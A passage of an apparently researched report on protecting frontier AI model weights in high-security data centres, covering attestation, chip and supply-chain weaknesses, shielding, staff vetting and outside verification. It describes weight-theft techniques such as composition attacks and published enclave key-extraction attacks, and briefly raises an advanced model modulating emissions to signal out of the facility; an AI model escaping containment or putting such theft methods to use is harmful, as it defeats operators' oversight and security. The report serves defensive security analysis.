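3. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running in the protected area, and includes the temporary public key.
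4. A key service checks the signature and compares the software with an approved version. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The protected area decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and starts answering queries.

The host relays all these messages but can't read the key. If an intruder swapped the inference software for a version that saved a copy of the weights, the attestation would change and the key service would refuse to release the key. (An outside party could check the same attestation as evidence of what the machine is running.)

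The key service is also a target. If it runs in an ordinary cloud account, a thief who takes over an administrator's login can edit the access policy and request the key directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key service to run inside a protected area too. An SIDC would need a local key service anyway, because a machine behind one-way links can't exchange messages with a remote service. Operators could connect the key service only when the inference machines start up.

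Old software is another risk. If engineers replace a flawed inference program but forget to remove the old version from the approved list, an attacker could start that version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw. Operators must also ensure that the key service refuses any machine running in debugging mode, which lets an observer see inside the protected area.

### Where AI chips fall short

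The protected area can be on the AI chip itself, in which case the server's main processor (CPU) only passes along encrypted data. A weaker arrangement adds a second protected area on the CPU, which decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the AI chip. An attacker who defeats the CPU's protection can then steal the weights, however good the AI chip's protection is.

Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have this kind of dependence, relying on a protected area in the CPU both to isolate their memory and to verify the code they run. They add that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models. A cloud customer mainly worries about hostile software and prying administrators, but an OC5 attacker might get a technician into the room. In a cold boot attack, for example, someone restarts a machine or removes its memory, then reads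 what remains of the contents before they fade.

The SL5 draft therefore calls for tamper protection wherever the weights exist unencrypted, including the chip's computing cores and memory. For example, a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attempt to open it. The draft also requires encryption on the links between chips, because a large model runs on many chips at once.

Nvidia's newer Rubin generation extends encryption of those links across a whole rack of 72 chips. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the bandwidth between Rubin chips is 3.6 terabytes a second each, twice Blackwell's. A link that fast could carry a 2-terabyte model in just over half a second, so an unencrypted one would be well worth tapping. But encrypting the links does not by itself end the AI chip's dependence on the CPU or protect weights that a chip has already decrypted. A buyer would need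 separate assurances from Nvidia on both points.

Attackers can also misuse operations the chip is supposed to allow. AI chips mostly multiply a table of input numbers by a table of weights. If a compromised host supplies the identity matrix, a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, the product is the weights themselves. The host can then have the chip export the result as it would an ordinary answer. Both operations carry valid signatures, so checking each program's signature doesn't prevent the theft. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

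### Two ways to close the gaps

The draft mainly proposes giving the AI chip control over its own isolation. The chip would cut off the host's access to the chip's memory before decrypting anything, and restore access only after encrypting the results. The host could not override this, even with full administrator rights. The chip's firmware could also check that operations run in an approved order, to prevent composition attacks. Ascend-CC, the research design that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base, combines both ideas, but it was designed around Huawei's chips, which an American national security facility is unlikely to buy.

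An operator can't add these features to a finished chip, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to require them in purchase contracts while the chips are still being designed. A small facility would have little influence over Nvidia's plans, so it would probably depend on larger customers to ask for the same features.

The alternative is to restrict the chip to a few large, verified programs, known as fused kernels. In the simplest case, one program would take in a query and release only the finished text. The host could not stop it halfway or request the result of a single multiplication. The draft leaves open whether the approach is practical for the work AI companies do, including inference.

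Fused programs don't fully replace isolation controlled by the chip. On Blackwell, the CPU's protected area helps keep unapproved code off the AI chip, so an attacker who compromises the CPU might load a different program. The operator would have to include the CPU and its software in the trusted computing base and keep both as simple as possible.

RAND claims that operators can build SIDCs with proven technologies. With chips like Blackwell, this is plausible only if other defences make up for what the chips lack. Fixed software and one-way links would have to keep intruders off the host, while guards and locked rooms would have to keep them away from the hardware. That may be enough, but the chips would then provide less of an independent layer of defence than RAND's benchmark calls for.

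### Tampering before delivery

All these protections assume that the chip is what its maker designed. Someone who alters it during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could also replace a part in transit, or steal the key the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. With that key, the attacker could sign their own firmware, and the chip would accept it as genuine.

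The draft calls for buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. Testers would check that the host can't read protected memory, that the attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. For critical hardware in general, it suggests X-raying the parts, analysing their materials and testing them electrically, before first use and periodically afterwards.

These methods are best at finding crude tampering. An X-ray can show an extra component on a circuit board, and electrical measurements may expose a counterfeit. A small change among a chip's billions of transistors is much harder to find. A hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal could pass every functional test.

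Random sampling can miss altered chips, especially when there are few of them. Suppose a facility buys 2,000 chips, of which an attacker has altered 20. If inspectors examine 100 at random and recognise every altered chip they examine, they have about a 64% chance of catching at least one. If the attacker has altered only one chip, the chance is 5%. An SIDC could examine every circuit board instead, since it buys most of its equipment before opening and accepts few deliveries afterwards. Custom parts would also make substitutions easier to notice, although an attacker might use them to identify which shipment to intercept.

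Inspectors will miss some well-made backdoors, so designers should plan for a few hostile chips. Such a chip may be able to read weights, but it still has to get them out of the building. One-way links and a hardware limit on outgoing data restrict it just as they restrict hostile software.

Using two makers can help, but only if their devices are arranged in the right way. For example, the NSA's rule of placing two makers' encryption devices in a row keeps data encrypted if one device has a flaw or a backdoor. If each maker independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%.

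By contrast, buying half the AI chips from one company and half from another weakens secrecy if both sets of chips hold the weights, because an attacker then needs to compromise only one maker. The chance that at least one is compromised rises to nearly 10%. A second supplier still protects the operator against shortages, which is one of the draft's reasons for wanting a diverse supply base. The best place to use two makers in an SIDC is therefore at the boundary, where every answer could pass through a checking device from each in turn.

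Two different brands may still share a chip factory or a software library. Under the draft, buyers should investigate their suppliers' suppliers, and those companies' own suppliers, and pass security requirements down to the relevant subcontractors. The draft also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source of some components. Private companies can use the programme only under a government contract, so a national security SIDC could use it more easily than a commercial one.

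Software tools are part of the supply chain too. At a 2016 security conference, researchers showed that a build process for protected programs downloaded some of its tools over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have substituted malicious versions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds as one safeguard. Separate teams compile the same source code and check that the results are identical, so an attacker would have to compromise every team's tools in the same way. An SIDC rarely changes its software, so its operator could feasibly do this for every release.

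### A room built for intelligence material

For the building, Thiergart and colleagues draw on Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 and its technical standards, which govern the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The draft applies these standards to "Red Zones", which contain every system with network access to the protected models.

The walls, floor and ceiling must form a barrier without gaps and muffle sound enough to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are banned unless safety codes require them, and any that are required can't open and need shielding against light and radio waves. People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Wireless equipment is forbidden, so everything inside uses cables.

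ICD 705 also requires alarms on every entry point and motion detectors inside. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock all sensitive material in approved containers when they leave, and within five if the material stays out. An SIDC's servers can't run inside a safe, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply. In that time an intruder could remove a drive, but its contents should be encrypted. A device the intruder attached to a circuit board would be more dangerous, which is one reason RAND's benchmark has staff inspect equipment about once a week.

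The building also has to keep the machines' unintentional signals from escaping. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these signals. Red Zones need radio shielding around the perimeter and dedicated equipment to smooth the power draw so that changes in load don't reveal data.

Inside a Weight Enclave, the racks that process protected models need their own shielding. The draft specifies a reduction of 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal to one ten-billionth of its power. The rack shielding is a second barrier if the room's shielding has a gap. It also addresses the more speculative threat that an advanced model might vary its machine's emissions to send a message out.

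Ordinary data centres have little of this protection. FAI found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions unless classified information is involved. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the know-how behind AI models, drew on consultations with 20 specialists. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were necessary or cost-effective, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists have probably seen more of the relevant attacks, although outsiders can't check that experience.

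An AI data centre is also hard to seal. It needs far more electricity and cooling than an office where analysts read documents, and every pipe, duct and cable that passes through the wall could weaken the shielding. Thiergart and colleagues think ICD 705 may need an updated version and additions specific to AI. They haven't settled how strong the rack shielding should be, or how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several zones share. Designers need these answers before construction starts, because shielding is hard to add to a finished building.

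### Five levels of staff

A trusted employee can walk through the mantrap. The SL5 draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances complete. The requirements increase with each level:

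| Level | Extra vetting | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None beyond the form and basic checks | Sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring |
| 3 | More detailed checks | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Report travel and accept two-person approval |
| 5 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Follow special rules for weight custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

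Monitoring also increases, from occasional criminal-record checks to close observation of what custodians do on sensitive systems. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Only level 5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including a visiting engineer from the chip maker, needs a level 5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do.

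The draft's two-person rules are meant to stop an employee recruited by a spy from acting alone. Cryptography can enforce them by splitting a key so that neither person holds enough of it to decrypt the weights. The rules fail if the spy recruits both members of a pair, so NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty.

Rotation works better with a larger staff. Twelve custodians can form 66 pairs. If a spy recruits two of the twelve and managers choose pairs at random, the two will work together on about one shift in 66. With four custodians, it would be one shift in six. A small staff gives a spy fewer people to approach, but makes it more likely that two recruits will end up alone with the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest mandatory holidays and rotating duties as another safeguard, because a replacement may notice something the usual operator has been hiding.

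Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt that it is strong enough. A company can check only the sources that the law opens to it, whereas a government can also consult intelligence records. The law may also require a company to reveal its suspicions to the candidate. Under a California statute described in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the US Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns.

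Government help could avoid this problem. Just Security proposes that officials keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. It also suggests that Congress could override the state rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, lists help with vetting and physical security among the aims. The memorandum also ordered a plan to give the government access to computing, including by commissioning high-security AI facilities.

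Vetting is especially difficult for companies that depend on researchers from abroad. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated in other countries, according to figures that Just Security cites. Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct, and reserving the most rigorous checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. It warns that a blanket ban on foreign staff would drive talent to competitors.

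An SIDC avoids much of this difficulty because it needs operators and guards, not leading researchers. A facility working for an intelligence agency could hire people who already hold clearances. But government vetting did not stop Ana Montes from spying for Cuba, so the facility would still need the two-person rules.

### Knowledge that leaves with people

Perfectly protecting a model's weights would not stop a rival from learning how to make a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better architecture or training method. Participants in the RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

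A stolen training method could be worth more than any single model to a state with good engineers but too few chips. Unlike stolen weights, which a thief can use at once, a method still requires chips, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to one model after another. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the requirement to an eighth.

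An SIDC needs to hold only some of this knowledge. The model's architecture and the software that runs it efficiently have to be in the building, and RAND's design is intended to protect them along with the weights. Guarding the weights also helps protect the training methods, because stolen weights can reveal some of them. The facility's staff never need to learn these methods, but the developer's researchers use them every day in offices that may have much weaker security.

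The experts judged that even amateurs could feasibly steal insights in several ways, including through exposed passwords, social engineering and former employees. To protect against the strongest states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would confine work on the most sensitive insights to approved sites, restrict researchers' travel and perhaps provide living quarters on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret areas. These rules would be hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several fields, and the experts disagreed about whether the protection would justify the drawbacks.

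## What an outside party would have to establish

An operator could take every precaution described so far and still struggle to convince anyone else that the weights are safe. The statement "this facility is secure" combines five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who could get that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The design is sound | Specifications, proofs and the threat model | Anyone to whom the operator gives the documents |
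| The building and chips match the design | Visits during construction, dismantled sample parts | A regulator, or a host state for the building itself |
| Staff run it as designed | Logs, camera footage, interviews, signed statements from chips | A regulator, or a government customer with cleared inspectors |
| Nothing has changed since the last check | Tamper-evident seals, continuous monitoring, surprise visits | Anyone with a permanent presence on site |
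| No less protected copy of the weights exists elsewhere | Records of every copy since training, whistleblowers, intelligence | Nobody completely, though a state with good spies may learn a lot |

The design is the easiest to check because reviewers don't have to enter the building. They can read the specifications, rerun the proofs and look for losses the designers missed. RAND's strategy went through peer review, as all its research reports do, but nobody can review an SIDC's circuits until someone has designed them in detail.

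To confirm that the building matches the design, inspectors need to visit before the walls are closed. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, lists such visits as a way to rule out hidden rooms, but notes that they can't easily do so for an older building. Chips are harder to check than buildings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe checking whether a scanned chip matches its design files as an open research problem. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay about using chips' protected areas for outside monitoring, calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem.

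An outside party would have to combine several sources of evidence about daily operation. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking chips' signed statements to access controls and tamper-evident cameras whose footage third parties could view. Much of the technology exists as separate pieces, but Aarne says there are no standards precise enough for a regulator or a treaty to use.

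All this evidence goes out of date, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. An audit of an SIDC should stay accurate for longer because its software is fixed, but an intruder can attach a device to a circuit board without changing any software. If the device has to stay in place for three days, an inspector who visits on one random day in every 30 has a 10% chance of seeing it. A later inspection that finds nothing doesn't rule out an earlier theft, so an outsider needs an unbroken record of the site from the day the weights arrived.

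### Four kinds of outsider

A commercial customer mainly wants to know that nobody else reads its queries and that it gets the model it paid for. It may not care whether someone steals the weights. Ruiloba Portilla points out that a company could substitute a cheaper model without customers noticing. Apple, Google and Meta already run services meant to hide queries from the companies hosting them, but according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, users still have to trust the chip maker, outside network operators and the systems that look for abuse. An intelligence agency is in a stronger position because it can require inspections in its contract and send its own cleared staff.

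A home regulator can go further if the law lets it demand drawings, question employees and protect whistleblowers. It has good reason not to rely on the operator's word, because private firms don't suffer all the harm from a breach, as IAPS points out. But regulators lack an agreed standard for assessing security. NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres offers a gap analysis and basic recommendations. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether accreditation by a company's own security chief provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. IFP has proposed that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and prototype them in a government facility, which would also give officials some practice at assessing such a facility.

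An allied host state can watch construction, deliveries and the power supply. The operator will probably still keep the host's officials away from the weights, since Brookings warns that even close allies' legal and intelligence arrangements may not match American interests. Putting the data centre abroad also makes the developer's own government an outsider, so officials in Washington would need evidence that the host hadn't interfered with the building.

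A rival state might want assurance if both countries had agreed to limit the use of a dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that monitoring every use of a model is difficult unless its weights stay in a few places. Another party would have to be able to verify that those places are secure, including against insiders. The rival would then be inspecting a building designed to keep its own spies out. If its inspectors found a weakness, they could pass it to their intelligence service instead of reporting it, so a clean report from them should give anyone else little reassurance.

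Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because that could make verification much harder. RAND recommends SIDCs for national security, so some of the most likely sites may be among the hardest for a rival to inspect. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort and installed purpose-built hardware. A rival could then learn which computations the machines perform, but might still not know whether anyone can steal the weights.

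### Details that help both inspectors and attackers

The details that would convince an inspector may also help a thief, though this is less of a problem for the design than for daily operations. Cryptographers have long tried to build systems that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. By that standard, an operator could publish its message formats, the specifications of its boundary devices and the proofs. Publishing guard rotas, alarm positions or unrepaired flaws would be riskier, because an attacker could use them immediately. Officials already make this kind of distinction. The 2025 study of weaknesses in American data centres circulated in full inside the White House, while Perrigo saw a redacted copy.

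Confidential review is one compromise. A commenter on *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* argued that chip designs need not be public if the law requires makers to let outside experts audit them under non-disclosure agreements. The commenter cared more about whether the designers had made the audit manageable. This could work well for a domestic regulator, since a court can punish an expert who leaks, but a non-disclosure agreement would do little to restrain a foreign intelligence officer.

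Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who need temporary access to another country's code might live on site and have limited contact with home for a time. If AI is advancing quickly, what they learned could be obsolete within months or a couple of years. That may be true of a model's architecture, but knowledge of a weak point in the shielding remains useful until the shielding is repaired or replaced.

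Inspectors can avoid seeing some secrets by staying outside a facility and checking what crosses its boundary. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. An inspector can similarly measure the capacity of an SIDC's outward link without reading any answers. MIRI favours physical limits of this kind over trust in software. But weights are harder to catch at the boundary than missiles, because a drive holding them fits in a pocket, and measuring one cable doesn't show that there isn't another.

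Cryptography may eventually reduce the conflict further. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that suitable hardware could let people prove they had not misused a system without revealing other sensitive data. The same approach could confirm that a chip runs approved software, but it can't confirm that the guards are alert.

### Getting evidence out of a sealed building

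An SIDC's isolation rules out many of the usual ways to gather evidence. An outside auditor can't log in to inspect the systems, and security staff should distrust even a measuring instrument, because it is a foreign device.

A facility with one-way links can still send out small pieces of evidence. If it sent one signed status report of one kilobyte a day, two terabytes of weights would take more than five million years to leave by that route. An outsider could also send a fresh question in through the inward diode and receive the signed reply through the outward one. The reports would need a fixed format and an independent check, because even one kilobyte could carry a 256-bit encryption key.

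Video is much more dangerous because a camera feed of 2 megabits a second needs about 60 times the capacity of the 32-kilobit link that would delay a theft for a year. An attacker who took over the feed could send out two terabytes in about three months, or in six days after 16-fold compression. Inspectors should therefore watch the footage inside the building, which would suit a regulator with an office on site better than a customer who expects a live view.

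Staff can also provide evidence of violations, but an SIDC has few staff, which makes the operator's own misconduct easier to hide. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 18% with ten people and 98% with 200.

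### Copies nobody has declared

Perfect evidence about one building would not show whether copies of the weights exist elsewhere. The training site had a copy, and there may be backups or a second facility. Thiergart said in 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. If thieves have a 1% chance per year of stealing the model from the SIDC and a 20% chance of stealing it from the training site, the combined risk is 20.8%. Eliminating the risk at the SIDC would reduce that only to 20%.

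The developer can promise to delete the other copies, but it can't prove that it has. Anyone who holds ordinary digital data can copy it, so no message from the holder can establish that the data is gone, as *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) explains. According to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), a deletion certificate could at most show that the holder had deleted one copy.

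Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state generally cannot be copied. Someone who holds a file encrypted in quantum states can therefore destroy it and prove that they can no longer recover the contents, even if they later learn the key. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a related way to detect whether someone has stolen an encrypted file. Such methods might one day protect stored weights, but today's AI chips compute with ordinary bits, so once a chip has decrypted the weights, they can be copied like any other file.

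No measurement inside the SIDC can fill this gap, although records can support a narrower claim about what did not happen there. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that if a data centre can account for nearly all its significant workloads, observers can conclude that no large forbidden one took place there. That reasoning applies only to the site itself. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared activity as a separate problem, to be addressed partly through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They aim to detect large groups of AI chips, which need power and cooling. A spare copy of the weights is harder to detect because it can be stored on a switched-off drive.

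A developer could make the claim easier to support by encrypting the weights from the start of training, allowing decryption only in approved hardware, and recording every release of the key. An outsider would then have to verify the history of one key instead of searching for every file that might contain the weights. This approach would be hard to apply to a model that researchers have already copied freely. A customer who only wants private queries can ignore this problem, but it may matter more than anything inside the SIDC to a regulator or a rival trying to contain a dangerous model.

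### When the operator controls the evidence

An operator that specifies the chips, writes the software, keeps the logs and employs the guards could falsify evidence at every layer. It could show inspectors a flawless specification and install something else, or edit the record of who entered the server room. More evidence doesn't help much if the operator produces all of it.

Outsiders can look for evidence that the operator doesn't control, such as a chip maker's signature, a power company's meter readings and a building contractor's drawings, and check that all of it matches the operator's account. To keep a false account consistent, the operator would need accomplices at several companies, any of whom might talk. This is a reasonable safeguard against a company that cuts corners, but a much weaker one if the state is behind the deception, because a government may be able to compel the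 operator and all its suppliers to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart expect the same problem with a data centre that two rivals both have to trust, since each would need to be confident that nobody in the chip supply chain, from Nvidia to TSMC, had planted a vulnerability.

### Whether vertical integration helps

RAND's approach of designing every layer for one purpose gives an outsider less to examine. FAI limited its study of security standards to data centres with one owner, one tenant and one function, because the number of cases to analyse grows rapidly with more kinds of hardware, ownership and use. An SIDC is similarly restricted, and its software stays the same between inspections, so a reviewer who has understood the system once can concentrate on looking for changes.

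Anyone with the files can also recheck a Lean proof without trusting its author. *Ax-Prover* (2025), a paper about an AI system that helps write these proofs, describes a cryptography researcher who used the system to verify a paper's central claim. The work took two days on a laptop and produced about 2,000 lines, with the necessary assumptions stated explicitly. With such proofs, reviewers of an SIDC could spend their time on the specification instead of searching thousands of lines of code for mistakes.

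Custom hardware is harder for outsiders to verify. Independent researchers can buy a popular chip, attack it and publish what they find, but they may never examine a device made for one building. The guarded links between classified networks are a discouraging precedent because, according to Daughety and colleagues, they are mostly closed to independent security verification. If only one company makes the device, that company may also control the design files and test equipment, leaving an inspector with nothing independent to compare the device against.

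The operator could reduce this problem by ordering ten boundary devices when it needs five and letting the outsider choose five to take apart. If the maker had altered one of the ten, the outsider would have a 50% chance of selecting it, but would still have to recognise the alteration. This works better for small boundary devices than for AI chips, which are expensive and far more complicated. On balance, vertical integration makes it easier to judge whether the design is sound but harder to establish that the hardware matches it, and it makes no difference to the problem of undeclared copies.

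Designers control every layer, so they could build in ways of producing evidence, as Aarne recommends. RAND's published summary of the SIDC strategy does not discuss verification by outsiders. This omission could affect the design, because Comer and Young remove any feature that the facility's goals don't require. A port that sends out signed status reports would be an obvious candidate for removal unless the designers had made outside verification a goal.

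## Remote attestation as evidence

A port for signed status reports is worth building only if outsiders can learn something from the reports. The obvious report to send is a remote attestation, a signed statement of what software a machine is running. An SIDC's machines already produce attestations to obtain the key to the weights, and an outside party could use them to check the operator's account of the facility.

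### How a chip produces a signed report

At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives from it a private key for signing attestation reports. The manufacturer also issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips. Anyone who extracts the secret can forge reports. Many chips have a simpler protection called secure boot, which blocks software that the maker hasn't signed. Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot needs no secret on the chip, only a public key that nobody can overwrite.

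When the machine starts, each program measures the next one before handing over control. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the program's code, and changing a single character of the code produces a completely different hash. Nothing measures the first program, so the maker usually fixes it permanently in the chip, which makes it hard to tamper with but impossible to patch.

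The chip puts the fingerprints and its firmware version into a report and signs it. The outsider's computer checks that the signing key has a valid certificate from the manufacturer, then compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. If the source code is public, anyone can build the program and calculate the expected fingerprint. The outsider sends a secret, such as a confidential query, only if these checks pass.

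A server that runs a large model needs several attestation reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how they combine on machines with an Intel processor and Nvidia AI chips. The processor produces a report on the software in its protected area, and each AI chip produces one on its own state. The AI chips release their session keys only after the whole chain has passed the check.

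On Nvidia's B300 systems, this check doesn't yet let a customer verify the program that manages the links between AI chips, the program's configuration, or the tables that route data across those links, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). The data is encrypted in transit, so this gap alone doesn't expose the weights.

### What a valid report proves

If nobody has extracted the key, a valid report proves that a genuine chip measured particular software when the machine started, but not that the software is safe. The chip will accurately report a program's fingerprint even if the program has a serious flaw. An intruder who exploits that flaw after start-up may change what the machine does without changing the fingerprint.

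The attestation report also doesn't establish where the chip is or whether anyone has physically tampered with it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying an AI chip and its place on a network from small differences in timing, without relying on the manufacturer's keys. This method would be hard to use on an SIDC, which has no ordinary network connection and deliberately hides its timing.

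An attestation report covers only the machine that signed it, so no number of valid reports from an SIDC would reveal an undeclared copy of the weights elsewhere.

If the software fingerprints the file of weights as well as the programs, a customer can detect a substituted model. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes attesting to properties of large models, but it assumes the hardware is trustworthy and does not cover physical attacks, such as swapping one AI chip for another.

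Outsiders also have to trust a design they can't easily examine. Nvidia's confidential computing is proprietary and highly complex, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which tried to reconstruct how it works.

### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the protected areas of server chips. All three exploited the chips' memory encryption, which produces the same output whenever the same data is written to the same place in memory, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets. Early protected areas used stronger encryption but covered only a few hundred megabytes. Server chips have to protect up to a terabyte, so their makers chose a faster, weaker method.

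A fourth attack, published in May 2026, needed no physical access at all.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | Physical attacks are out of scope |
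| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, indirectly, Nvidia Confidential Computing, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope. Nvidia: physical controls reduce the risk |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan processors | None, software only | AMD saw no need for action |

The names in the second column are the vendors' brand names for their protected areas. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, put the cost of the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, said someone with brief access to a server's circuit board could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. It named maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to that access.

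The most serious challenge to attestation as evidence is *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted signing keys from Intel machines that had every security update, and could then sign valid attestation reports for software running with no protection. They built the necessary equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, while an earlier study had put its cost at about $170,000.

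The researchers also passed Nvidia's check without using a protected AI chip. Nvidia's reports were not tied to a particular protected area on the processor, so the researchers could present a genuine report from an AI chip in a different computer. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), this weakness affected the H100, H200, B100 and B200. The researchers attacked copies of real services, not the live systems.

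Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three generations of Xeon processors as affected and keeps physical attacks out of scope. Intel told Goodin that stronger memory protection would significantly raise the cost of owning the machines. It also told the researchers that an update couldn't fix current processors. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

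AMD derives a separate signing key for each firmware version, so that someone who breaks an old version can't sign as a newer one. The processor hashes a root secret repeatedly, and older versions receive a value further along the chain. Hashing can't be reversed, so an attacker with an older version's value can't compute a newer key. But in the BadFuse attack, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret itself, which let them forge a report for any version.

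AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need to act, because the attack depended on a vulnerability the company had already disclosed. That disclosure does little to protect someone relying on the reports, since an attacker can use an old flaw to imitate a fully updated processor. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with this design, so an SIDC could avoid it by buying newer processors, but the weakness behind TEE.fail would be harder to avoid.

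### When the operator is the suspect

A spy who wants to attack an SIDC's processors has to get past the guards, work quickly and leave no sign, whereas the operator can take a server to a workshop and spend a year on it. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which may suit an ordinary cloud customer but is inadequate when the operator is the party under suspicion.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what these protections are supposed to guard against. Buyers could easily have believed this too. Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about secure enclaves were confusing, misleading or false, and RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's statement that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

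An operator could deceive outsiders without touching the machines in the SIDC. It could buy another server of the same type, extract its key elsewhere and use that key to sign reports for the whole facility. An inspector who examined every machine in the building would not find the extra server.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from listed processors in places known to be physically secure. Suppose one processor in 10,000 has a leaked key. A list of 2,000 processors would have an 18% chance of including at least one with a leaked key, whereas a check that accepted any of a million genuine processors would almost certainly accept a forgery. The list works only if nobody can attack the processors after they are listed. For an SIDC, an outsider would have to record each processor at installation and seal the server so that nobody could open it unnoticed.

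Some services now check that a processor is in a recognised cloud data centre, an idea that *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also explores. This helps when an unknown operator might be running the server at home. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users couldn't tell whether a server was in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". But an SIDC's location is not in doubt, and confirming that a server is inside the building doesn't show what the operator has done to it.

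A government might also order an honest operator to attack its own machines. Goodin found it unclear whether a court could force a cloud company to do this.

### Services that invite outside checks

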